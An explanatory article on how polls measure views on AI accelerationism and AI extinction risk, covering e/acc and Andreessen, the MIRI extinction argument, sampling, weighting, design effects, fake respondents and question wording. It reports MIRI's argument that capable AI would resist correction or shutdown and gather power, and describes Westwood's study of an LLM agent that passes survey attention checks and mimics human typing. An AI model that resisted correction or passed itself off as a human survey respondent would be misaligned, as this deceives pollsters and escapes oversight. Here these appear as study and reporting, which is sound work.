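# Polling on AI Accelerationism and AI Extinction Risk: How It Is Done and How to Read It

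## Accelerationism, the extinction-risk view and the parts of a poll

Polls on AI accelerationism and AI extinction risk are meant to measure how many people want companies to develop artificial intelligence (AI) faster and how many think it could wipe out humanity. Published figures for the share of people who "fear AI extinction" range from a few percent to nearly three quarters. Changes of mind can hardly explain a gap that wide, and understanding it requires some knowledge of both views and of how polls work.

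### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began online in 2022. Its supporters believe people should speed up technological progress, especially in AI, and not restrain it. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces the movement to a May 2022 tweet by a pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos, who later admitted that the announcement was partly a joke. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI risk among its main causes. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of a live audio chat, Verdon says the founders met in such chats and bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety.

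The reasoning followed two months after the tweet. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, start from physics. Matter tends to arrange itself so as to capture energy and use it up, and life is one such arrangement. Intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation. So, on a larger scale, is capitalism, because companies compete for resources and the ones that are useful to civilization get more of them. The two founders then turn against central control. They cite a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, by which a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members, and they infer that regulators who suppress variety slow the whole process down. Regulators also work from crude models of a chaotic system, with information that decays on its way up the hierarchy. Better, on this view, to let the market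 discover what a new technology is good for. (Fisher's theorem is about natural selection, so its use for economies is an analogy.)

The founders describe their aim as following the "will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilizations. In the *Notes*, they profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Verdon considers himself a post-humanist, meaning he expects minds to leave biological bodies in order to spread to the stars. In a comment underneath, one reader objected with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills her nutrients back into the soil. The objection is fair, because even if physics favors some future, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to hasten it.

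Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made a plainer case for accelerationism, with much less physics. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which the firm published in June 2023, he called the development and spread of AI a "moral obligation". He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that it has no more wants than a toaster. He also opposed new restrictions. He argued that campaigns for regulation join sincere reformers ("Baptists", after the supporters of Prohibition) with people who profit from the rules ("Bootleggers"), and that the Bootleggers usually get what they want.

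Andreessen (2023) went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October. He counts population, natural resources and technology as the three sources of economic growth. He argues that only technology can drive growth forever, because population is shrinking in rich countries and natural resources are limited. He also believes that everything good comes from growth, so he sees holding technology back as a harm in itself. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, and he called deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Beff Jezos and bayeslord head his list of "patron saints".

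Andreessen and Verdon want somewhat different things. Andreessen hopes for 50 billion people and calls the machinery of technology and markets pro-human, while Verdon cares about intelligence, whatever it runs on. A pollster could describe accelerationism as faster cures or as making way for digital minds. Both descriptions match something accelerationists believe, but pollsters should expect very different answers to them. Accelerationism in a wider sense is the opinion that AI should be developed faster or with fewer restrictions, which plenty of people may hold without having heard of e/acc.

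Accelerationists might argue that people are dying now of diseases and accidents that better AI could prevent, and that some of them die because of every delay. Nobody holds an inquiry into these deaths, because nobody can name the victims of a cure that doesn't exist yet. Accelerationists might add that earlier technologies also set off panics, and that the world lost decades of clean energy because the cautious got their way on nuclear power. In their view, nobody warning of the danger from AI has made a prediction that can be tested. They would conclude that building AI is the decent thing to do, because the harm from delay is certain and the danger is speculative.

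### The extinction-risk view

The extinction-risk view is the opinion that advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing or permanently disempowering humanity. Critics often call it the doom position and its holders "doomers".

The best-known text of the extinction-risk view is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The Center, a non-profit in San Francisco, wanted to make the concern easier to voice and to show experts how many of their colleagues shared it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited living computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed. The statement doesn't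 give a probability, date or policy, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% can both sign it.

*The Problem*, a 2025 document by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a full argument for the extinction-risk view. MIRI's researchers have worked on the question for two decades. The argument's first step is that AI will not stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating any human player in three days. The document therefore argues that once developers reach human-level AI, they should soon expect superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all mental tasks.

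MIRI also expects such a system to act as if it had goals. Finishing a long and difficult task means getting around obstacles, and a system that reliably does so is goal-directed in the sense that matters here. The chess program Stockfish, for example, pursues a win relentlessly without having feelings about it. For almost any goal, being switched off or having the goal changed is an obstacle, while money and power help. A capable enough system would therefore tend to resist correction and gather resources, whatever its goal.

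MIRI argues that the goals will probably be wrong because developers don't write them in. Developers train a system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outward behavior is acceptable, and they can't yet tell what goals it has learned. The usual analogy is evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but gave them a taste for sugar, and humans then invented sweeteners with no calories. The argument doesn't require the AI to be malicious. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and its president, draw a comparison with orangutans in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that most people wish orangutans well, but people destroy their forests anyway because they want the land.

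MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments act aggressively and soon, and they want governments to halt AI development. People in the field use the term p(doom) for a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These estimates are not very stable. MIRI quotes Hinton giving a 10% chance within 20 years and, in a 2024 Q&A, a risk of more than 50%.

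The "if" in the book's title matters for polling. The book's central claim, as quoted by Lawfare, a legal and security affairs site, is that everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". A respondent who thinks superintelligence is two centuries away could accept this claim and still tell a pollster that AI is unlikely to end humanity in the next fifty years.

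People who hold the extinction-risk view argue that companies are racing to build machines that can outthink everyone. They say nobody knows how to give such a machine good goals that will stay good once it is powerful. Engineers normally learn by fixing what fails, but in their view a failure here might leave nobody to fix it.

Critics reject different steps of the argument. Andreessen denies that software has goals at all. The chess example partly rebuts this, since Stockfish isn't alive either, but it doesn't show whether a far more general system would be as single-minded. According to Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, many people in the industry accept that superintelligence will arrive and be powerful, and disagree with Yudkowsky only about whether developers can give it good goals. In the article's own view, the weakest step is the claim that superior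 intelligence would bring enough power to kill everyone. All of these people might answer "no" to the same survey question for very different reasons.

### Facts, values and policies

Each position combines beliefs about facts (how likely is a catastrophe, and how many lives would AI save?), values (is building AI a duty, and would it matter if machines replaced us?) and policy (should developers go faster, slow down or stop?). Andreessen's June essay contains a belief of each kind (the idea of killer AI is a confusion, building AI is an obligation, new restrictions are a mistake). MIRI states its factual and policy beliefs at length but mostly takes for granted the value that connects them, that the end of humanity would be a terrible loss.

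Suppose that AI would save 10 million lives a year, a made-up figure. A one-year delay would then mean 10 million more deaths. About 8 billion people are alive, so if only they count, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 10 million divided by 8 billion, or about an eighth of one percentage point. Andreessen thinks that a delay would not lower the chance at all, so to him it would only lose lives. MIRI thinks that a halt could lower it by a great deal. Two people who agree on how many lives AI would save and how much a delay would reduce the risk can still disagree about whether to delay. If one of them also counts the generations who would never be born, a far smaller reduction is enough for that person. The calculation also assumes that the delay would work as intended.

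So people can hold these beliefs in almost any combination. Someone may expect extinction but oppose a pause because they think rival countries would ignore it. Someone else may dismiss extinction but want strict rules because of fraud, lost jobs or what chatbots tell children. Some of the best-known figures hold mixed views too. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement while running companies that build the technology. The founders of e/acc object to decisions about AI being driven by fear, but The New Atlantis reports that they have repeatedly said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, which bayeslord called valuable "reliability engineering".

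A poll question measures one part of a person's view at a time. If a poll finds that most people want safety tests for AI, that tells us about their policy preferences. It doesn't show that they expect extinction or that they want AI slowed down, because a person can want AI products tested and still want them released sooner.

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, separates what people think about a thing from how they feel about it and what they do. "Fears AI extinction" can therefore mean that a person judges extinction possible, dreads it or is willing to vote on it, and a person may do the first without the other two. In the database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI that the review examined, the vast majority of the public-opinion questions were about what people think.

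### The parts of a poll

Dreksler and colleagues write that the problems of survey research come down to two central issues: choosing and reaching respondents, and choosing and wording questions. An invented example shows where each issue arises.

A town has 100,000 adults, half of them under 50, and its newspaper wants to know how many of them would like AI to be developed faster. Those adults are the population, the group the result is supposed to describe. The newspaper can't question them all, so it picks names at random from the town register and gets 1,000 replies. The people who replied are the sample. The question is "Should companies develop AI faster than they do now, at about the same pace, or more slowly?", and the answer options are "faster", "about the same pace", "more slowly" and "not sure".

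Older people are more likely to reply, so only 300 of the 1,000 respondents are under 50. Of these, 120 (40%) choose "faster", compared with 140 (20%) of the 700 older respondents. A plain count gives 260 out of 1,000, or 26%, but people under 50 make up half the population and only 30% of the sample. The newspaper corrects for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known population figures. Each younger respondent counts as 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67 people, and each older one as 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The weighted total is 200 + 100 = 300 out of 1,000, so the newspaper reports 30%. The correction works only if the younger people who replied hold similar views to the younger people who didn't.

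Another random draw would have given a slightly different figure. The margin of error is the range around a percentage that allows for this, usually at 95% confidence: if the newspaper repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the ranges it calculated would contain the town's true share. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a share *p*, the formula is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

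With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 1,000, the margin of error is 2.8 percentage points. Weighting raises it to about 3.1, because the 300 respondents under 50 now count for half of the result, so the true share plausibly lies between 27% and 33%. Population size hardly affects the margin, and a random sample of 1,000 would be nearly as precise for a whole country. The margin is larger for smaller groups, such as people under 50, whose figure is based on 300 replies and has a margin of about 5.5 points. The margin of error doesn't account for confusing questions or false answers.

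Finally, the newspaper publishes a topline, the document that gives each question's full wording and the overall percentages. In this poll, 30% answered faster, 36% the same pace, 24% more slowly and 10% not sure. An editor could use these figures to write "Only three in ten want faster AI" or "Two thirds don't want AI slowed down". Both headlines are true, and a reader needs the topline to see that they describe the same poll.

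The newspaper could also have chosen another format for its question. An agree/disagree question asks respondents to react to a single statement, and could use Andreessen's sentence about deceleration causing deaths. This format is quick, but some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which is called acquiescence bias. A forced choice avoids this bias by making respondents pick between two or more stated positions, such as "AI companies should move faster, to bring the benefits sooner" and "AI companies should slow down, to reduce the risks". But it also makes people who have no opinion, or who partly agree with both positions, pick a side, and the results depend heavily on how fairly the pollster has written each position.

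On a scale, respondents place themselves along a line, such as from "not at all worried" to "very worried" or from 0 to 10. Scales measure strength of feeling, but whoever reports the results has to decide which answers count as worried. Adding "somewhat worried" to "very worried" can double the number of people reported as worried from the same answers. In a ranking, respondents put several items in order, such as AI, inflation, crime and health care. A ranking shows how much AI matters to people relative to the other items, but not how much it matters in absolute terms. Someone who is terrified of AI may still rank another item higher because they are more afraid of losing their home.

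An open-ended question has no answer options. The pollster asks something like "What worries you most about the future?", respondents reply in their own words, and someone then sorts the replies into categories. The answers show only what is already on people's minds, so someone who would have ticked "very worried" about extinction on a scale may well write about rent instead.

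## Whom to ask: samples, weights and false answers

Before writing any questions, a pollster has to decide whose opinion to measure and how to reach those people. Either decision can change the result by several percentage points, and the published margin of error reflects only part of that uncertainty.

### Adults or voters

Three American polls from 2026 illustrate the usual choices. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of adults by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March poll, also of adults. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which does research and polling on advanced AI, reports a June poll of likely voters in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

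All adults are the broadest population that pollsters usually sample. Registered voters are easier to find because they are on a list, and pollsters such as Fox News (2026) draw names from it at random. There is no list of likely voters, so pollsters have to guess who will turn out, usually from past voting or what people say they intend to do. Politicians care most about voters, so polls meant to influence them often use likely voters. But AI will also affect people who never vote, and a poll of likely voters leaves them out, so it can't show what "Americans" think.

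The choice matters when groups that vote at different rates hold different opinions. Older Americans vote more, and AIPI found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. Replacing five in every hundred respondents from the youngest group with five from the oldest would raise the poll's measure of concern by 1.6 points (5% of the 32-point gap). The effect is small, but it probably raises measured concern in most likely-voter polls.

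### Random selection and volunteers

AP-NORC drew its 2,140 respondents from AmeriSpeak, a probability-based panel, which is a standing group of people recruited by random selection. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a July poll on the same panel. NORC selects at random from a list that covers about 97% of households, then contacts the selected households by mail, email, phone and in person. About 25% join. For each poll NORC draws panel members at random, and in July about 30% of those completed the survey. Multiplying the two rates gives a cumulative response rate of 7.4%.

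More than nine in ten of the people chosen at random are missing from the result. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organization, had a cumulative response rate of only 3% for a 2026 survey on its own panel. Random selection is still worth having because the pollster decides who gets in, so nobody can join three times under different names or sign up because they like answering questions about technology. The drawback is cost, since recruiting a representative sample and offering telephone interviews takes a lot of labor, as Pew acknowledged in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). Once the panel exists, a poll can be fairly quick. AP-NORC, for example, finished its September interviews in five days.

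Quinnipiac University also took five days to poll 1,397 adults. It uses random digit dialing, in which a computer generates telephone numbers, so it can include people with unlisted numbers. Live interviewers call landlines and cell phones, which reaches people who are never online. This is useful in a poll about AI. But interviewers are expensive, many people don't answer calls from unknown numbers, and some may give a more respectable answer to an interviewer than they would online.

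AIPI interviewed 1,007 people in two days. Its respondents came from opt-in panels, groups of people who volunteer to take online surveys, usually for payment. AIPI bought access through Cint Exchange, a marketplace that pools volunteers from many panels. Split Ticket's *Chaos In The Crosstabs* (2024) lists speed, large samples, more diverse respondents and lower costs as the advantages that supporters of opt-in polling cite.

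The best evidence on accuracy comes from questions with known answers. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* used such questions to test three probability-based panels and three opt-in sources. In the summer of 2021, about 5,000 people from each source answered the same questionnaire. Researchers weighted all six samples the same way and compared the results with 28 benchmarks from government data, on subjects such as health, work and voting. The opt-in samples missed by 5.8 percentage points on average, and the probability-based panels by 2.6. Among adults under 30, the opt-in samples missed by 11.2 points and the probability-based panels by 3.6, on the 25 benchmarks available for that group.

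All three probability-based panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while the opt-in samples came within about 3. Even after weighting, people who accept a mailed invitation to join a panel are evidently more civic-minded than their neighbors. They may also have firmer opinions on whether the government should regulate AI, though the benchmarks can't show that.

Sides (2024), in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, objects to dismissing opt-in polls altogether. In the 2020 presidential election they were more accurate than polls with random samples, and some firms, such as YouGov, get better samples than others. That is a fair defense of opt-in election polls, but it may not apply to polls on AI. Pollsters can weight a sample to match how people voted last time, which predicts very well how they will vote next time, but they have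 nothing comparable for opinions on superintelligence. In 2013, a task force of American pollsters, quoted in *The Accuracy of Measurements*, likewise found the evidence for non-random samples "less clear" outside elections.

In 2023 AIPI had YouGov repeat some of its questions with identical wording, and the results were close. This is reassuring about AIPI's particular suppliers, but YouGov also builds its samples from volunteers, so the comparison wouldn't reveal an error common to volunteer samples.

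### Working out the design effect

The margin of error is widest when opinion is evenly split. For a simple random sample of *n* people it is then about 98/√*n* percentage points, and most pollsters publish this maximum. Real samples are less precise than that, mainly because of weighting. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of an estimate over that of a simple random sample:

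margin of error = 1.96 × √(design effect × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A standard approximation of the design effect from weighting alone is *n* times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. In the invented town poll, 300 people counted as 1.67 each and 700 as 0.71, which gives a design effect of 1.19. The design effect grows as the weights become more unequal.

Readers can calculate a poll's design effect from its published sample size and margin of error, without seeing the weights. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 people and reported a margin of ±2.9 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of ±2.12 points. Dividing 2.9 by 2.12 and squaring the result gives a design effect of about 1.9, which means the 2,140 interviews are about as informative as 1,140 from a simple random sample.

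The same calculation works for other polls. Public First interviewed 2,064 adults online for Politico in September, with a margin of error of ±2.2 points, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The Economist/YouGov (2026) questioned 1,682 adult citizens in February, with a margin of ±3.1 points.

| Poll | People | Published margin | Margin if simple random | Design effect | Equivalent random sample |
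|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 2,140 | ±2.9 | ±2.1 | 1.9 | 1,140 |
| Quinnipiac University | 1,397 | ±3.3 | ±2.6 | 1.6 | 880 |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 | ±4.2 | ±3.1 | 1.85 | 540 |
| The Economist/YouGov | 1,682 | ±3.1 | ±2.4 | 1.7 | 1,000 |
| Politico/Public First | 2,064 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 | 1.0 | 2,000 |

The Politico poll has the smallest margin of the five, probably because that margin makes no allowance for weighting. With AP-NORC's design effect it would be about ±3.0, so the two polls are probably about equally precise. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, also has a margin of ±2.2, even though the firm says it weighted the sample. Readers should compare sample sizes rather than margins unless they know that both pollsters calculated their margins the same way.

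The margin of error on the difference between two polls is larger than either poll's own margin. For AP-NORC and AIPI it is √(2.9² + 4.2²), or about 5 points, so a smaller gap could be chance even if both had asked the same question of the same population. Margins are also larger for subgroups. In AP-NORC's July poll, the margin was ±3.7 points overall, ±6.0 for Republicans and ±8.2 for independents. AIPI's smallest groups contain roughly 200 people, which gives a margin of about ±9 points if the design effect is the same.

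All of this assumes a random sample, and AIPI never sampled the public at random. Its ±4.2 margin of error is only meaningful if volunteers, once weighted, answer like other people of the same age, sex, race, education and past vote. Picking names at random from a panel doesn't help much, because the panel members are themselves volunteers. This limits what Bryson Gillette's statement that "All respondents were randomly selected" can show.

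Pew's benchmark study gives an idea of how much error the margin can leave out. A simple random sample of 5,000 people has a margin of error of ±1.4 points, and chance alone should produce an average error well below that. The average errors in the study were 5.8 points for opt-in samples and 2.6 points for probability-based panels. Most of that error came from who took part and how truthfully they answered, and interviewing more people from the same source wouldn't have removed it.

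### False answers and rare opinions

Some respondents answer without reading, and some lie to get paid. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020), a Pew study, measured how common this is. It used more than 60,000 interviews collected in the spring of 2019, with at least 10,000 from each of six sources. It counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living outside the United States, repeatedly gave written answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything.

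Kennedy and colleagues found that bogus respondents made up 4% to 6% of three opt-in panel samples, 7% of a sample from a website for paid online tasks, and 1% of two panels recruited by mail. When asked what elected leaders in Washington should get done, some people pasted in biographies of George Washington.

These respondents bias the results because they lean toward positive answers, whereas random answers would mostly have added noise. Of the bogus respondents, 78% said they approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% said they approved of Obamacare, a very unusual pair of opinions. When they were removed from the opt-in panels, the share who thought the country was heading in the right direction fell by 2 points. Pew Research Center's *Bogus respondents bias poll results, not merely add noise* (2020) shows that results hardly changed for questions without a positive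 option, such as which party people trust more on the economy.

In AI polls, this adds to the acquiescence bias of agree/disagree statements. AIPI also asked forced-choice questions, but its highest figures (82% to 86%) came from agree/disagree statements. A few points of those figures could be false agreement, but a large majority would remain.

Careless answers can greatly inflate estimates of rare opinions. Suppose that 2% of people want no limits on AI at all, and that 5% of respondents pick at random among three options. The other 95% contribute 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 points, and the random group contributes a third of 5, or 1.7. The result is 3.6%, nearly double the true figure. An opinion held by 60% would come out at 58.7%, an error too small to notice. Almost half of the people recorded as holding the rare opinion picked it by accident, so a breakdown of them by age or party would largely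 describe careless respondents. If the 5% instead said yes to everything, a yes/no question would put the rare opinion at 6.9%.

Pew's experiments show how large the effect can be. In 2022 its researchers asked opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes, though the true share rounds to zero. In December 2023 an Economist/YouGov poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that 3% agreed when Pew put the same statement to its own randomly recruited panel a month later. If about 18% of young respondents said yes to everything, that would be enough to raise 3% to 20%. That is plausible, since 15% of opt-in respondents under 30 in the benchmark study answered yes to at least ten of sixteen unrelated questions.

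Strong accelerationist views are probably rare, and so are people who work in AI. Bryson Gillette found that 52% of respondents who said they worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, a higher share than in any other group listed. Those same respondents supported heavily regulated development even more, so at least a few must have supported both. Some engineers may really be undecided, but people who falsely claim an interesting job and approve of whatever they are shown would produce the same pattern, so I would not use the 52% as evidence about AI engineers.

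The age gap in AIPI's poll is somewhat suspect for a similar reason, because false answers in opt-in samples are concentrated among people who say they are young. There was almost no age gap in Quinnipiac's telephone poll, where 78% of the youngest generation and 82% of baby boomers were very or somewhat concerned about AI. The gap in AIPI's poll may well be real, since AIPI asked a different question, which made people weigh concern against excitement. Confirming it would require a randomly recruited sample.

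Pollsters try to catch false answers with attention checks, questions that test whether respondents are reading. In a study by Kennedy and colleagues, 84% of the bogus respondents passed a check that told them to "please choose Silver below", and a check for answering too fast missed 87% of them. People who take surveys for a living recognize these checks. AIPI gave less weight to respondents who failed its checks, and AP-NORC removed 83 interviews from its July poll for speeding, skipping at least half the questions or giving the same answer all the way down. Both steps are sensible, but neither can do much about respondents who lie carefully. Pew Research Center (2026) has since compared attention checks with two other methods, a commercial screening system and matching respondents to a national voter file.

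### Answers written by machines

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), published in the journal PNAS, that software can pass the attention checks meant to screen it out. He built a program that uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to take online surveys. For each survey, the program is given an invented person's age, sex, race, education, income and state, and it remembers its earlier answers. It pauses as if reading, moves the mouse, and types one key at a time, making and correcting mistakes. Its instructions are a single prompt of about 500 words, with no guidance on particular questions.

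Westwood ran each main experiment 300 times, each time with a new invented person. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. On one question, humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It also adjusted its answers to fit the person's education. When asked for state capitals, it got 95.5% right as someone with a postgraduate degree and 30% as someone who hadn't finished high school. Westwood warns that a foreign government could instruct such programs to push a poll in a chosen direction.

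Westwood's experiments show that a machine can answer a survey convincingly, but not how many machines do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that a program would also have to get into a panel, build up a believable history and avoid checks on devices and accounts, none of which Westwood tested. They also complain that he withheld his code. PNAS rejected the reply. One of its authors works for Prolific, a company that supplies online respondents, and another used to advise it, but the distinction between answering convincingly and getting into a panel undetected is a good one. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025), a response from another panel company, accepts that programs could bias results and argues that the problem can be solved.

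Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, have since tried to measure the problem. They put twelve detection tests into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, to several AI programs, and to samples from seven online platforms. More than 16% of the people tested in person failed some of the tests, so the researchers kept only the five that humans rarely failed. These included tests for unnatural typing rhythms, responses to hidden instructions that only software would read, and knowledge that few people have.

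Only 2.4% of the people interviewed in person failed any of the five. The rate on the platforms ranged from 6.0% at Prolific to 41.0% at one that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. It was 11.8% at Cint Theorem, which is from the company that supplied AIPI. But that was 9 people out of 76, and AIPI used a different product, Cint Exchange. The figure is a reason to ask AIPI about its screening, not an estimate of false answers in its poll. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in text.

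Better programs could have gone undetected, since an expert who knew all the tests built one that was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned. A petty fraudster would lose money on it, but a government that wanted to sway a poll might accept the cost, and AI has been getting cheaper quickly.

Zhang and colleagues also asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among responses that failed the tests and 1.04 among those that passed. Machine answers are therefore especially harmful in a poll on AI, because people who use AI to take surveys are likely to think well of it, and the AI's answers may favor it too. In an ordinary opt-in poll today, though, human respondents may still be a bigger problem than machines. Research described in the Association for Psychological Science's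 *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* traced many apparent bots to paid survey-takers abroad who spoke little English.

### AI users in online panels

A poll can be skewed even when everyone answers honestly, if it includes too many people of one kind. People who join online panels spend time online and are used to filling in forms on a screen, so they might use AI more than the public does. SSRS, an American polling firm that sells a competing product, says in *Half of Americans using AI chat on weekly basis* that opt-in panels "skew toward tech enthusiasts".

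Independent evidence supports this, but it is limited. GESIS's *Digital technologies and sampling* compares two groups within one German panel and finds that people recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms had used ChatGPT more than those from a general social survey. In the United States, the clearest finding is that panels differ widely. *From I've Heard of That to I Use It* (2025), by EMI, a company that supplies survey samples, reports that 51% overall had used ChatGPT in the past 30 days, but 36% in one panel and 71% in another.

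The random samples disagree too, so it is hard to say which of those panels is closest to the truth. Pew found in 2026 that 49% of adults had ever used a chatbot (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). SSRS's *More than half of Americans use AI chat weekly* (2026) reports that 52% had used a major AI platform in the past week. In Quinnipiac's telephone poll, only 27% volunteered that they had never used AI tools. The most likely explanation is that people understand "chatbot", "AI platform" and "AI tools" differently.

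Suppose half the public uses AI, and 40% of users but only 15% of everyone else want faster development. The true figure for the whole public is then 27.5%, but a panel in which 65% use AI would give about 31%. Weighting by age and education would remove part of the difference, since young and educated people use AI more. Neither AP-NORC's July poll nor AIPI's was weighted by AI use. A pollster can check for this problem by asking the panel a question on AI use copied from a survey with a random sample, and comparing the answers. The pollster can also publish the results for users and non-users separately.

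## Asking whether AI could end humanity

The share of people who seem to fear extinction can differ by forty percentage points or more depending on the question asked, compared with the few points that a change of panel usually makes. American polls from May to September 2026 put that share at 73%, 63% and 27%.

The highest figure, from a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, combines the 38% of adults who were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Two weeks earlier, Public First had asked adults, for Politico, about the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity, and The Express Tribune reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, published by the online magazine The Argument, reports that 27% of registered voters in the magazine's own poll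 thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

Two older polls widen the range. Yahoo/YouGov interviewed 1,770 adults in October 2025, and Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports that 53% of them thought it very or somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a think tank, asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, and 4% picked AI while 42% picked nuclear war.

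| Poll | Question | Answers counted | Result | Sample and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | How concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% | Adults, published 30 September 2026 |
| Politico/Public First | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63% | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September 2026 |
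| Yahoo/YouGov | How likely is it that "AI will destroy humanity"? | Very or somewhat likely | 53% | 1,770 adults, 23–27 October 2025 |
| The Argument | How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | Likely | 27% | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities | Which of these is the most likely cause of human extinction? | AI | 4% | 2,444 adults, April 2023 |

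Table entries in quotation marks are the published wording. The others summarize the question and can leave out details that affect the answers.

### What moves the figure

Any two rows of the table differ in several ways at once, so the best evidence on wording comes from surveys that put several questions to the same people. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 respondents both which cause of extinction was most likely and how likely AI was to cause it. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause. But the think tank estimated that 9% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. It also estimated that 28% worried at least a fair amount in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. Since the date and the sample were the same each time, the spread from 4% to 28% is due to the questions alone.

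Pollsters first have to choose whether to ask how concerned people are about extinction or how likely they think it is. Rethink Priorities points out that respondents may take "concerned" to refer to how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still say they are concerned, because the loss would be total.

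In the one poll that allows a direct comparison, only slightly more people were concerned about AI causing human extinction than thought it likely. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens how likely and how concerning they found each of nine possible causes of extinction. For AI, 44% said it was at least somewhat likely and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. For nuclear weapons, the figures were 70% and 66%. The big exception was an act of God, which 62% thought likely but only 42% found concerning, perhaps because some believers expect such an end and don't dread it. The two AI figures may be close partly because respondents answered the questions one after the other and wanted to be consistent. Even so, the choice between "concerned" and "likely" probably explains less of the variation in the table than it first seems to.

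Many people who tell a pollster that they are concerned about extinction evidently don't spend much time thinking about it. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, fewer than 10% of adults worried about AI "a lot" or more in daily life. In the same month, YouGov found that 18% were "very concerned" about AI ending the human race. The daily-life question covered all the negative effects of AI, which should have raised its figure.

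Asking whether AI "could" end humanity sets a lower bar than asking whether it "will", and Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" contains two hedges. In the week of the Politico poll, two Anthropic employees publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity within ten years at 10%, according to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report in Chinese by the Russian state news agency. A respondent who shared that estimate would surely be among Quinnipiac's 73%, and could truthfully tell Public First that the risk is "significant". But The Argument asked whether extinction is likely, and a 10% chance is not likely, so its poll would count the same person as unworried. The Argument's 27% therefore leaves out many people who hold the extinction-risk view, including some who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement.

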